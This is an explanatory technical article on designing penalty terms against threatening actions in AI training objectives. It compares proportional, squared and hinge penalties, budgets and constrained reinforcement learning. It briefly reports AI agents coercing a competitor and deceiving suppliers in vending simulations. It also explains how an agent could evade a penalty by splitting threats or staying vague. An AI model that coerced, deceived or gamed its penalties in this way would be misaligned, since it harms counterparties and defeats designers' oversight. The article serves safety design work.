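# Penalty terms for threatening actions in AI objectives: the shape of the penalty, its weight, and how both fail

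## What a penalty term is and how it enters an AI objective

A penalty term is a part of an AI system's objective that discourages a chosen kind of conduct. The objective is the number that training is meant to maximize, if it is a reward, or minimize, if it is a loss. To discourage threats, designers can score each of the system's actions for how threatening it is, multiply that score by a weight, and subtract the result from the reward. Training then favours a threat only where the threat adds more to the reward than the penalty subtracts.

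An objective without a penalty term can favour threats. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) concluded that, under mild conditions, an AI system that maximises risk-adjusted financial return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective allows sufficiently for the risk of doing so. Their setting is finance, but the same worry applies to any task in which threats raise the score, because a search for the highest-scoring behaviour will tend to find them.

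### Reward, policy, episode and the general formula

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. For a language model, the state might be the conversation so far and the action its next reply. A policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

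With a penalty, the reward at each step becomes

penalised reward = r − w · φ(c)

where r is the ordinary reward for the task, c is the threat score of the action, and w is a fixed weight, chosen before training. The function φ is the penalty shape, meaning the way the penalty grows with the score. If φ(c) = c, the penalty is proportional to the score; if φ(c) = c², it is squared, and bears lightly on mild threats and heavily on grave ones.

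*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) contains about the simplest possible case. The agent plays Craftax, a survival game that researchers use as a test environment, and collects the game's own reward. In one task, killing a passive creature such as a cow is an easy way to get food, and a detector subtracts 10 points for every kill. In the formula, c is 1 when a kill happens and 0 otherwise, and w is 10. Squaring c would change nothing here, because the shape of a penalty matters only when c can take values between 0 and 1.

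*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a design for self-driving cars that includes a graded penalty, proportional to the number of people a manoeuvre is expected to injure. The designers leave this hand-written penalty off by default and use it only in experiments on its effect. They rely mainly on a reward model, a second network that has learned to score actions from human judgements.

Where training starts from a loss, the sign flips:

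total loss = task loss + w · φ(c)

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the proportional version of this sum as a common way to handle requirements in deep learning. They attribute its popularity to practical advantages: it leaves a single number to minimise, it requires only differentiability, which lets training compute how a small change in the model would change the sum, and a training step often takes about as much computation as it would without the penalty. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) gives an example in which a predictor minimises its mean squared error plus a weight times the absolute value of a statistic for discrimination. Prediction error rises as the weight increases. Such a term is also called a soft constraint, because it discourages violations but still allows them when the gain elsewhere is large enough.

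The general formula subtracts a penalty, but some graded penalties multiply by a safety score instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. For each reply to a safety-related prompt, one reward model gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, another gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is h · s. This equals h − h · (1 − s), which fits the general formula with the reply's "unsafety", 1 − s, as c and its helpfulness, h, as the weight w. So the more helpful a reply is, the more it loses by being unsafe. A reply with s = 0 earns nothing however helpful it is, which a fixed w does not guarantee.

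### Two meanings of "threatening", and two things a score can measure

In one sense, to threaten is to coerce someone by proposing to make them worse off unless they comply, whereas an offer is a proposal to make them better off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. Alice values the advertisements only as leverage. If Bob refuses and she goes ahead, she has wasted her money and he is worse off too.

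AI systems have produced threats of roughly this sort in simulations. The third-party digest *Andon Labs* describes a test in which AI agents ran competing vending machines after a prompt warned them that all but the most profitable would be shut down. An earlier version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. The digest lists this among outlier behaviours. Coercion like this is awkward to score because "worse off" needs a point of comparison, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline. The cut-off would leave the competitor worse off than if supply continued, but perhaps not worse off than if the two had never traded.

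In the other sense, conduct is threatening when it raises danger with no demand attached. A car that passes cyclists too closely threatens them in this way. Safety research often scores danger by the agent's visits to unsafe states. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui describe one common formulation that uses the expected number of visits and another that uses the probability of entering an unsafe state at all. A forum post, *Toward a Dynamic Definition of Ethical Violation in AI*, proposes a similar test for ethics, in which an action is a violation if it raises the estimated risk by more than a small threshold or if the total risk passes an upper limit.

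A score that measures danger can miss coercion, especially when the coercion succeeds. If Bob gives in, Alice never runs the advertisements she threatened, and a score that counts only the harm done is zero. A score that detects demands will miss the reckless driver, who demands nothing. Neither score covers bad conduct in general. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models did not collude in a simulated vending business, but all three deceived suppliers. A penalty on threats alone would not penalize that deception.

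The number c can also measure either severity, meaning how bad the threatened harm is, or probability, meaning how likely the action is to be a threat at all. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean a certain threat of moderate harm, or an ambiguous sentence with an even chance of being a grave threat. Confusing the two is fairly harmless under a proportional penalty, because both cases should get the same penalty on average. It matters more under a squared penalty, where the certain, moderate threat should get a penalty of 0.25w and the even chance of a threat with severity 1 should get 0.5w on average. Scores in actual use can blend severity and probability. On the OpenAI scale that Yuan and colleagues describe, a reply gets zero for a violation that is either severe or definitive, and borderline, low-severity cases get values in between.

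### A negotiating agent

To compare penalties exactly, suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to negotiate prices with a customer. The agent decides only how severe a threat to attach to its demand. The severity is a number x from 0 to 1. At x = 0 the agent makes no threat, somewhere in the middle it warns of late deliveries, and at x = 1 it threatens to cut the customer off and ruin its business. Threats work on this customer, so the agent gains b · x, where b is a positive number.

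The threat score here measures severity and is equal to x. One negotiation is one episode. Leaving out whatever the agent earns regardless of threats, its objective is

b · x − w · φ(x)

With a proportional penalty this becomes b · x − w · x, and with a squared penalty it becomes b · x − w · x².

For simplicity, the example assumes that a threat twice as severe gains the agent twice as much. It also assumes that the gain, b · x, is net of any losses the threat causes the agent, including the risk of having to carry it out, and that the score measures the severity of every threat without error. These assumptions may all fail in real bargaining, but they ensure that any difference in what the agent does comes from the shape and weight of the penalty.

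### Budgets, violations and the constrained problem

Designers may prefer to set a limit on threatening instead of choosing how heavily to penalize it. This limit, the budget d, is the largest threat score, or the largest number of violations, that they permit. "Violation" can mean an act that breaks the rule, such as killing a cow in Craftax, or the amount by which a score exceeds the budget. For the negotiating agent, that amount is x − d whenever x is larger than d.

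A second Craftax task in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* has a budget of this kind. The agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, fewer than it typically takes when unrestrained, and loses 10 points for each unit beyond that. An agent that takes 11 units therefore loses 30 points. This is a hinge penalty, which is zero up to the budget and grows beyond it. In the general formula, φ(c) = max(0, c − d), whereas a plain proportional penalty applies from the first unit.

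The experimenters also varied what happens after a violation. Under one rule, the first violation ends the episode. Under another, the fourth does. Under the last, the agent takes the penalty and the episode continues. When a violation ends the episode early, the agent loses 10 points plus all the reward it could still have earned, so the stated weight can be a poor guide to how strongly a penalty deters.

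A budget can also replace the penalty in the statement of the problem. The constrained problem is:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Cost here means the threat score added up over an episode. Wachi and colleagues count this formulation among the most popular in safe reinforcement learning. It has no weight. The designers state a limit, d, in the same units as the score, and a policy whose cost exceeds d is ineligible regardless of its reward. A policy that stays within the limit is called feasible.

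A limit on expected cost can still allow severe threats if they are rare enough. Let the threshold d be 0.2 for the negotiating agent. A policy that makes the gravest possible threat in one negotiation out of five, and no threat in the other four, has an average cost of exactly 0.2, so it is feasible. Wachi and colleagues set out seven formulations, some of which rule out such a policy. One of the stricter ones requires the cost to stay at or below the threshold at every step, with probability 1.

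### Two possible confusions

Language-model training often includes another penalty, which is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities and is not directly related to harm. When developers tune a model with reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. This is called a KL penalty because the difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

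Oesterheld and colleagues propose a related loss for training a model to respond to a harmless substitute threat, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money, just as it would respond to the advertisements. The main term measures how far the model is from doing so. An optional term measures how far its response to the ordinary threat has drifted from what it was before training. This optional term penalises any change, good or bad, so if the model made threats freely before training, the term would help preserve that habit.

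The phrase "quadratic ethical loss" can also mislead. It describes a squared penalty on a score for unethical conduct, w · c² in the notation above, but it does not appear to be the name of a standard method. The established term is the quadratic penalty method, which belongs to general optimisation. *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) uses this method in reinforcement learning, subtracting a weighted sum of squared constraint terms from the objective, but its constraint concerns the consistency of the agent's value estimates and has no ethical content. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) combines squared terms with multipliers, which are weights adjusted during training. The explicitly ethical penalties in Craftax and the self-driving design are instead a fixed amount per violation and an amount proportional to casualties, respectively.

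### Four positions

Designers who agree that threats should count against an AI system can still disagree about how. Some would subtract a fixed amount per unit of threat and accept any threats whose benefit to the agent still exceeds the penalty. Others would make the penalty grow with the square of the threat score, so that one grave threat is penalized much more than several mild ones with the same total score. A third group would set a limit on threats and let training raise or lower the penalty's weight until the agent stays within it. A fourth would rule out some threats no matter how much reward they would bring. This last view draws support from an argument by Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that a single utility function runs into trouble when a system has several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another.

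## The case for a fixed price on threatening actions

A fixed penalty on threats is the simplest of the four positions. The agent maximises r − w · c with w held constant, so the usual optimisers and schedules work unchanged, and no second quantity needs updating alongside the model. Ramirez and colleagues, who oppose using fixed penalties to enforce strict requirements, concede that they are often an adequate baseline and that moderate tuning of the weight may be enough for an acceptable balance between task performance and violations.

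Some developers have returned to a fixed weight after others adopted weights that adjust during training. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to avoid harmful replies with a hinge penalty on the replies' average harm score. Human judges compared its replies to 1,172 prompts with those of a model trained with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that adjusts the weight. With ties counted as half a win, the fixed-weight model won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the model that scores harm, so the fixed weight may account for only part of the advantage.

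A fixed weight also makes the trade-off explicit. If w is 10, one unit of threat cancels ten units of reward, and anyone who reads the objective can dispute that rate. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which each norm, such as safety or privacy, has a score that turns negative when the system violates it. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of the violations, each multiplied by the importance of its norm, and one fixed weight determines how much that sum counts against the task reward. Batzorig and colleagues kept the penalty proportional because it is then convex, has a slope almost everywhere, and is easy to interpret, since it grows in proportion to severity.

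### The negotiating agent at a fixed price

The wholesaler's agent gains b · x from a threat of severity x and pays w · x, so its objective is (b − w) · x. This is a straight line, and its highest point depends only on which way it slopes:

- If w is greater than b, the line falls as x rises, and the agent makes no threat (x = 0).
- If w is less than b, the line rises, and the agent makes the worst threat available (x = 1).
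- If w equals b, the objective is zero at every severity, and the agent is indifferent.

No weight makes the agent prefer a moderate threat. Suppose b is 10. At w = 10.1 the agent never threatens, and at w = 9.9 it threatens to ruin the customer. Designers who set the weight only 2% too low can therefore get an agent that makes the most severe threat instead of none.

They are also unlikely to know b exactly, and b will differ between customers. A customer with several other suppliers might have a b of 6, and one with no other supplier might have a b of 14. With w at 10, the agent doesn't threaten the first customer but makes the gravest threat to the second, who is less able to withstand it.

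In this example the penalty falls only on threats, so setting w far above any plausible b would solve the problem. Some legitimate behaviour, such as firm bargaining, also raises real scores, so a heavy penalty suppresses it too. How heavy the penalty can be without suppressing too much depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest weight that kept the average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

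Ramirez and colleagues found a similar jump when they trained a simple classifier. It had to sort 200 points from two equally large classes while assigning at least 70% of them to one class, and the penalty was meant to push it towards that share. They tried twenty weights between 0 and 100. Every weight up to 1 left the share at about 50%, and every weight from 4.6 upwards drove it to practically 100%. Only a weight of 2.15 gave a share in between, 76%. They spaced the weights by factors of about two, so a finer search would probably have found more intermediate shares, but within a narrow range of weights.

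For the negotiating agent, the jump comes from the assumption that a threat twice as severe always gains twice as much. Suppose instead that the gain levels off, so that a threat of severity x gains 10x − 2x². Extra severity then adds 10 − 4x per unit, and the agent stops where this equals the penalty per unit, w, which is at x = (10 − w)/4. With w = 9 it chooses a severity of 0.25, and with w = 8 it chooses 0.5. The penalty is still proportional, but a small error in w now causes only a small error in behaviour.

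### The convex justification

The example in which the gain levels off is convex, and a fixed weight has its best theoretical support in convex problems. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a graph is shaped like a bowl, so any point where it is level is a lowest point. For a reward, the bowl is upside down, and any level point is a highest point.

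Suppose the designers want the lowest possible task loss with a threat score of at most d, and that the loss and the score are both convex. The optimal multiplier, λ*, is the rate at which the task loss would fall if they raised d slightly. Ramirez and colleagues prove that if such a multiplier exists and w equals it, the solution to the constrained problem also minimises the penalised loss. Their proof assumes that the solution is not at the edge of the available choices. At that solution, the slopes of the task loss and the penalty cancel, so the penalised loss is level there. Because the sum of two convex functions is convex, this level point must be a minimum.

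With the levelling gain and a budget of 0.2, the best permitted severity is 0.2, where the marginal gain is 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. A fixed weight of 9.2 leads the agent to the same severity without a budget, since (10 − 9.2)/4 = 0.2.

The result is less useful when the gain is a straight line, which also counts as convex. The best permitted severity is again 0.2, and the optimal multiplier is b. At w = b, every severity maximises the penalised objective, including 0.2 and the threat of ruin. The theorem guarantees that the constrained solution is among the best choices under the penalty, but other best choices may exceed the budget.

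To use the theorem, designers also have to know λ*, which they can usually find only by trial and error or by solving the constrained problem itself. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, so there may be no fixed weight that gives the behaviour they want.

### Why the reward needs a ceiling

Even a well-chosen price gives little protection if the agent can earn unlimited reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, met this problem when they tried to put a price on an AI system's side effects in general. They give the system the utility function

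U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ is a fixed weight. To measure impact, they compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the system on. One version describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and R is the largest change in the probability of any combination of their values.

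Armstrong and Levinstein bound u but not R, so that the system cannot accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. Suppose instead that u has no bound and equals the number of paperclips made, and that μ is 10. A modest plan makes 98 paperclips with an impact of 1, for a utility of 98 − 10 = 88. A second plan seizes a region's industry and makes a million paperclips with an impact of 10,000. Its utility is 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 900,000, so the system prefers it.

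Raising μ to 1,000 would rule out the seizure, but the modest plan would then score 98 − 1,000 = −902, so the system would do nothing. An even larger plan, with a billion paperclips and an impact of 100,000, would still score 900 million.

If μ stays at 10 but paperclips beyond the first 100 no longer count, the modest plan still scores 88, and the seizure scores 100 − 100,000 = −99,900. Doing nothing scores zero, so the system will never accept an impact above 10, because the penalty would exceed the 100 it could earn. Once it has reached 98 by modest means, it can gain at most 2 more, which justifies at most 0.2 of extra impact. This is why it helps to meet Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that a score close to the maximum be fairly easy to reach.

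Pandit and colleagues' guarantee for language models rests on similar reasoning. If the reward for a reply always lies between 0 and M, a policy can gain at most M on average by exceeding the harm budget. A penalty weight of at least M/ε therefore keeps the best policy's average excess to ε or less. With M = 1 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, the weight must be at least 100. They state the result for rewards between −M and M, but the possible gain is then 2M, so this argument needs twice the weight. They chose a moderate weight without using the maximum reward, so the guarantee does not necessarily hold for the model they trained.

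A ceiling on the reward works only if the penalty can exceed it. Armstrong and Levinstein describe R as unbounded, but the version based on probabilities cannot exceed 1, because no probability can change by more than that. The whole penalty therefore cannot exceed μ. With μ = 10, any plan that raises u by more than 10 outweighs the penalty, however large its impact. The negotiating agent's threat score is also capped at 1, so the penalty for even its most serious threat never exceeds w.

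Armstrong and Levinstein were not confident that anyone could find the right weight μ safely. The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. They warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might lead to dangerous behaviour, with no useful range in between. They add that in some cases no weight may be safe, because the mere news that the system had acted could change the world considerably.

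### Whether a threat should have a price

Many people would object to the whole approach because it lets an agent make a threat whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, when threats should be prohibited. If a threat adds 11 to the agent's score and the penalty subtracts 10, the agent scores higher by making it. The penalty also doesn't compensate the customer who received the threat, since it only lowers a number used in training.

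A well-known study of human behaviour gives the objection some support. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* describes day-care centres where a teacher had to stay after closing time if parents collected their children late. When the centres began to fine late parents, significantly more parents came late, and the number did not fall when the fine ended. The explanation, as summarised by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine had turned extra care into a commodity.

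That perverse increase should not occur in an agent that only maximises r − w · c. When w rises, every behaviour loses value in proportion to its threat score, so a higher weight can only favour behaviours with lower scores. The parents presumably responded to what they inferred about lateness from the fine, as well as to its amount. A language model that has already picked up some reluctance to threaten from human writing may be a less clear case, and a study of parents is weak evidence about it either way. But the more basic complaint, that the agent may threaten whenever it gains more than the penalty takes away, applies to any fixed price that some gain can exceed.

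Defenders can reply that some harms are matters of degree. A wholesaler may want its agent to warn customers about late deliveries less often, or less bluntly, without forbidding the warnings. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the more natural choice for a soft preference, or for a stand-in measure with no clear threshold, where a strict limit could draw a sharper line than the problem warrants.

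Economists have had much the same argument about pollution, which a regulator can either price with a tax or cap. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that under standard convexity assumptions the two are equivalent if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. When the costs are uncertain, a price does well if each extra unit of pollution does about the same damage. The regulator can set the price equal to that damage and let firms, which know their own costs better, decide how much to cut. The advantage of a price also tends to grow with the number of independent firms, because a single price leads those that can cut cheaply to cut the most.

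By the same logic, designers who set w equal to the harm per unit of threat do not need to know b. Suppose the harm is 10 per unit and they set w at 9.5 by mistake. An agent with a b of 9.8 will make the worst threat instead of none, which gains 9.8 and does 10 of harm, for a net loss of 0.2. Although the agent's behaviour changes completely, the loss is smaller than the 0.5 error in the weight, because the error changes the agent's choice only when b is between 9.5 and 10, where the gain is close to the harm.

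This defence depends on harm growing in proportion to the score. Weitzman found that a price can do badly when damage climbs steeply beyond some point. The risk is greater if the cost of cutting each further unit is nearly constant, as it is for the negotiating agent with a straight-line gain, because even a tiny miscalculation can then lead to far too much pollution or far too little. The defence also assumes that the wholesaler's gain may be weighed against the customer's loss. That is plausible for a blunt warning about deliveries, but much harder to accept for a threat to ruin someone's business, which some would rule out however large the gain.

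## The case for squaring the penalty

A squared penalty suits threats whose harm grows faster than their severity score. A threat to ruin a customer may score ten times as high as a hint about late deliveries but do a hundred times the harm. If a threat of severity x does roughly h · x² of harm, designers can subtract w · x² from the agent's objective and set w equal to h. The agent then weighs its gain against the full harm at every severity.

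Proportional and squared penalties differ in their marginal penalty, which is the extra penalty for a little more severity. A proportional penalty has a marginal penalty of w at every severity. A squared penalty has a marginal penalty of 2wx, which starts at zero and rises with severity. Under the squared penalty, moving from no threat to a severity of 0.1 adds 0.01w, and moving from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19w, nineteen times as much.

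### The negotiating agent under a squared penalty

The wholesaler's agent now maximises b · x − w · x². It adds severity for as long as the marginal gain, b, exceeds the marginal penalty, 2wx, and stops where the two are equal:

x = b/(2w), or x = 1 if b/(2w) is more than 1

Doubling the weight halves the severity of the threat. With b = 1, a weight of 5 gives a severity of 0.1, and a weight ten times as large gives 0.01.

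Squaring the penalty removes the sudden jump that a proportional penalty produced. With b = 10, lowering the weight from 10.1 to 9.9 raises the severity only from about 0.495 to 0.505. At a weight of 10, a customer with b = 6 gets a threat of severity 0.3, and a customer with b = 14 gets one of severity 0.7. The more dependent customer still gets the more severe threat, but not the most severe one available.

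With a squared penalty, however, the agent never stops threatening entirely unless the severity scale has a smallest step. The marginal penalty is zero at x = 0, so the benefit of a very slight threat always outweighs its penalty, however large w is. At its preferred severity, the agent gains b²/(2w) and incurs a penalty of half that. If the mildest possible threat scores 0.05, its benefit is 0.05b and its penalty is 0.0025w, so a weight above 20b rules it out.

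Designers who want no threats at all can add a proportional term, so that the penalty becomes v · x + w · x². The agent then makes no threat if v is at least b, and otherwise chooses x = (b − v)/(2w), up to the cap of 1. Suppose b is 10 and the designers set v too low, at 9.9. With only the proportional term, the agent would threaten ruin, but with the squared term included at w = 5, it chooses a severity of 0.01.

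Squaring gives smooth behaviour only if the penalty curves more sharply than the gain. If the gain were b · x², the objective would be (b − w) · x², and the agent would again make either no threat or the gravest one. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, has a similar example of minimising −5y² + z² while keeping y equal to 1, with the penalty (μ/2)(y − 1)². For any μ below 10, moving y far from 1 lowers the first term faster than it raises the penalty, so the sum has no minimum.

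### Squared and linear penalties beyond a budget

Suppose the wholesaler tolerates severities up to a budget of d = 0.2 and wants a penalty only beyond that. With a squared hinge, the objective is

b · x − w · max(0, x − d)²

Beyond the budget d, the marginal penalty is 2w(x − d). The agent stops where this equals the marginal benefit b, at x = d + b/(2w), or at the cap of 1 if that is lower. At any finite weight w that keeps it below the cap, the agent exceeds the budget by b/(2w).

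With a linear hinge, the objective is

b · x − w · max(0, x − d)

Each unit of severity beyond the budget now changes the objective by b − w. If w is greater than b, the agent stops exactly at d. If w is less than b, it goes all the way to 1. With b = 1, the two hinges compare as follows:

| Weight w | Severity under a squared hinge | Severity under a linear hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 1 |
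| 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

A penalty is exact if some finite weight makes the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solution. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, the squared penalty is generally not exact at any weight. The linear hinge is exact under standard conditions, at least for local solutions, once its weight exceeds the largest optimal multiplier. In *Penalty and Barrier Methods for Constrained Optimization*, Freund (2004) proves the stronger result that, for convex problems, the two problems have exactly the same set of solutions above that weight. For the negotiating agent the optimal multiplier is b, which is why the linear hinge in the table starts to work between 0.9 and 1.1.

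The linear hinge is exact because it has a kink at the budget, where its slope jumps from 0 to w. This lets it hold the agent at the budget against any b between those values. The squared hinge has zero slope at the budget and steepens gradually, so the agent goes some way past the budget before the penalty's slope matches b. The kink can cause problems, though, because many optimisation methods rely on a slope that changes smoothly. Freund describes the quadratic form as the most common in practice.

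Designers can use the excess under a squared hinge to calculate b, how much the agent gains by threatening. If the agent settles at 0.3 with a weight of 5 and a budget of 0.2, then b = 2 · 5 · 0.1 = 1. (Freund proves a general version, in which such products approach the optimal multipliers as the weight grows.) The designers could then start the hinge at 0.1, and this agent would stop at the intended 0.2. But with a customer whose b is 2, it would stop at 0.3.

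### Why very large weights are difficult

Designers can make the excess as small as they like by raising the weight, but with b = 1 they need a weight of 5,000 to reduce it to 0.0001. Weights that large make training slow or unstable.

Suppose training also adjusts the price the agent asks for. The loss has a curvature of 1 in price and 2w in severity, where w is the penalty's weight. Gradient descent changes each quantity by the loss's slope with respect to that quantity times a step size. If the step size is above 1/w, the severity overshoots by more each time and training diverges. If it is below 1/w, each step removes less than 1/w of the remaining error in the price. Halving that error takes at least about 35 steps at a weight of 50 and 3,500 at a weight of 5,000.

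Such a problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* warns that this alone makes many standard algorithms perform poorly. Newton's method, which accounts for the curvature, is less sensitive to it, but when the weight is large, the approximation it uses may be accurate only very near the solution.

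A linear hinge doesn't need an ever-growing weight, but *Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (1998), a survey, describes this exact-penalty approach as apparently very sensitive to the weight chosen. If the weight is too small, the problem may have no bounded solution. If it is too large, the search slows down because it has to follow the constraints closely.

The usual remedy for the squared penalty is to begin with a small weight, solve the problem, raise the weight, and solve again starting from that solution. The textbook chapter suggests multiplying the weight by about 1.5 if the last round took a lot of computation and by 10 if it took little. *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraints-Handling in Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Zavala and Lee, 2020) applies a similar idea to the neural network that estimates future reward. A large penalty makes the true value change abruptly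 at the limit, which networks can have trouble learning. In a simple vehicle-control problem, raising the penalty gradually during training made the network's estimates more accurate and sped up convergence near the solution.

Raising the weight gradually makes its final value easier to reach but does not change the overshoot at that value. If the weight ends at 50, the negotiating agent still exceeds its budget by 0.01. The agent also threatens more while the weight is low, which matters if it trains on real customers.

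### Squaring each threat or the total

So far the agent has made one threat per negotiation. Suppose it can send ten messages, and the designers square the score of each message separately. Ten threats of severity 0.1 receive a total penalty of 10 · 0.01w = 0.1w, whereas one threat of severity 1 receives a penalty of w. The total severity and the agent's gain are the same, but splitting the threat cuts the penalty to a tenth. In general, the penalty for a total severity of T spread evenly over n messages is wT²/n.

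With b = 1 and w = 5, the agent therefore puts a threat of severity 0.1 in every message. Over ten messages it gains 1 and receives a total penalty of 0.5, whereas a single threat of severity 1 would have brought a penalty of 5. The smaller penalty is acceptable if ten veiled warnings really do a tenth of the harm of one threat of ruin, but a customer who gets all ten in one negotiation may well treat them as one larger threat.

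If the penalty squares the episode's total score, C, the agent can't reduce it by splitting one large threat into many small ones. Ten threats scoring 0.1 each incur a penalty of w, the same as one threat scoring 1. The agent's best total is b/(2w), or 0.1 for the whole negotiation, however many messages it sends.

But squaring the episode's total also removes the extra punishment for grave threats within an episode. Twenty warnings of 0.1 add up to 2 and receive a penalty of 4w, four times the penalty for one threat of ruin. Designers who care about both the worst message and the total could include a squared term for each. They would also have to decide where an episode ends, because an agent that deals with the same customer every week can still split its threats between negotiations.

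The agent also needs to keep track of the total. If the scores of earlier messages add up to C, a further message with score c adds w(2Cc + c²) to the penalty, so the same sentence adds more to the penalty late in a threatening conversation than early in a polite one. An agent that doesn't receive the running total as an input cannot reliably learn this difference.

### Squaring each episode or the average

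The total C usually varies from one episode to the next, and designers can take the square before or after averaging over episodes. The difference is the variance:

E[C²] = (E[C])² + Var(C)

Here E means the average over episodes. Suppose one policy makes a threat scored 0.1 in every negotiation, and another makes the gravest threat, scored 1, in one negotiation out of ten and none in the rest. Both have an average score of 0.1. If the designers square each episode's score and then average, the penalty is 0.01w for the steady policy and 0.1w for the concentrated one. The difference is w times the variance of the concentrated policy's scores, which is 0.09. If they average first and then square, the penalty is 0.01w for both.

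Squaring per episode therefore discourages rare, severe violations in a way that squaring the average doesn't. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because training uses averages over batches of episodes. Squaring a batch average includes only a small fraction of the variance, Var(C) divided by the number of episodes in the batch. With 100 independent episodes per batch, the concentrated policy would receive an average penalty of 0.0109w, hardly more than the steady one.

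### Why squaring a probability is a mistake

The case for squaring assumes that the score measures severity. Many detectors instead output the probability that a message is a threat. If the penalty for a real threat should be w, the expected penalty for a message with a 30% chance of being one should be 0.3w. Squaring the probability reduces it to 0.09w.

The squared penalty becomes a smaller fraction of the right amount as the probability falls. A message with a 1% chance of being a threat gets a penalty of 0.0001w, a hundredth of the correct 0.01w. An agent can exploit this by being vague. Ten messages that each have a 10% chance of being a threat contain one threat on average, but their penalties add up to only 0.1w.

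The penalty should square the severity first, then multiply by the probability. With weight w, a 30% chance of a threat with severity 0.5 should get a penalty of 0.3 · 0.25w = 0.075w. If a detector reports only the product of probability and severity, 0.15, squaring it gives 0.0225w instead. A single score that blends severity with certainty, like the one OpenAI used for safe completions, does not contain enough information to correct this error.

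### Noise and outliers

Even a pure severity score contains errors. Suppose the detector's reading equals the true severity x plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The average reading is x, so a proportional penalty is right on average. The average squared reading is x² + σ², so a squared penalty with weight w is too large by wσ² on average.

If σ² is the same for every message, this extra amount doesn't affect the agent's choices. But a detector may be much less reliable on some kinds of language. Suppose its typical error is 0.05 on ordinary messages and 0.3 on legal notices. A harmless legal notice then costs 0.09w on average, as much as a real threat of severity 0.3 measured without error. The agent learns to avoid legal notices even if they are perfectly proper. (If readings cannot fall below zero, errors on harmless messages no longer cancel, and a proportional penalty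 has a milder version of the same problem.)

Consistent detector errors also matter. If the detector reads every threat 0.05 too low, the slope of a proportional penalty doesn't change, so the agent chooses the same severity as before. Under a squared penalty, the agent raises the severity of its threats until the reading reaches b/(2w). With b = 1 and w = 5, it makes threats of severity 0.15, which the detector reads as 0.1.

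Squaring also makes outliers count for more. One false reading of 1 adds as much penalty as a hundred readings of 0.1 under a squared penalty, but only as much as ten under a proportional one. If the score has no upper limit, a single extreme reading can dominate a training step. Designers can cap the score, or use a penalty that is squared for small readings and linear for large ones, which statisticians call a Huber loss. Squaring does help with small errors, since a false reading of 0.05 on a harmless message adds a penalty of 0.0025w instead of 0.05w.

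### Quadratic terms in APPO and e-COP

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have used squared terms mainly to steady training. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presented APPO, which adds a squared term to an adjusting multiplier, a combination known as an augmented Lagrangian. A multiplier alone reacts late, so costs tend to swing above and below the limit. The squared term responds as soon as the cost changes and starts to act slightly before the policy reaches the limit.

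Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight simulated tasks, such as running under a speed limit or driving to a goal past obstacles. Its average cost was within the limit on all eight. On seven of them, no other method that stayed within the limit had a higher average return.

The most informative comparison is with an older method, PDO, because APPO becomes PDO when the weight on the squared term is zero. APPO's reward was 1,063 in one running task, compared with 998 for PDO, and 23.6 in one navigation task, compared with 16.2. In another navigation task, both had a reward of 28.1. Some results were very uncertain. In the task where APPO's reward was 23.6, its cost was 24.3, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19.7, against a limit of 25.

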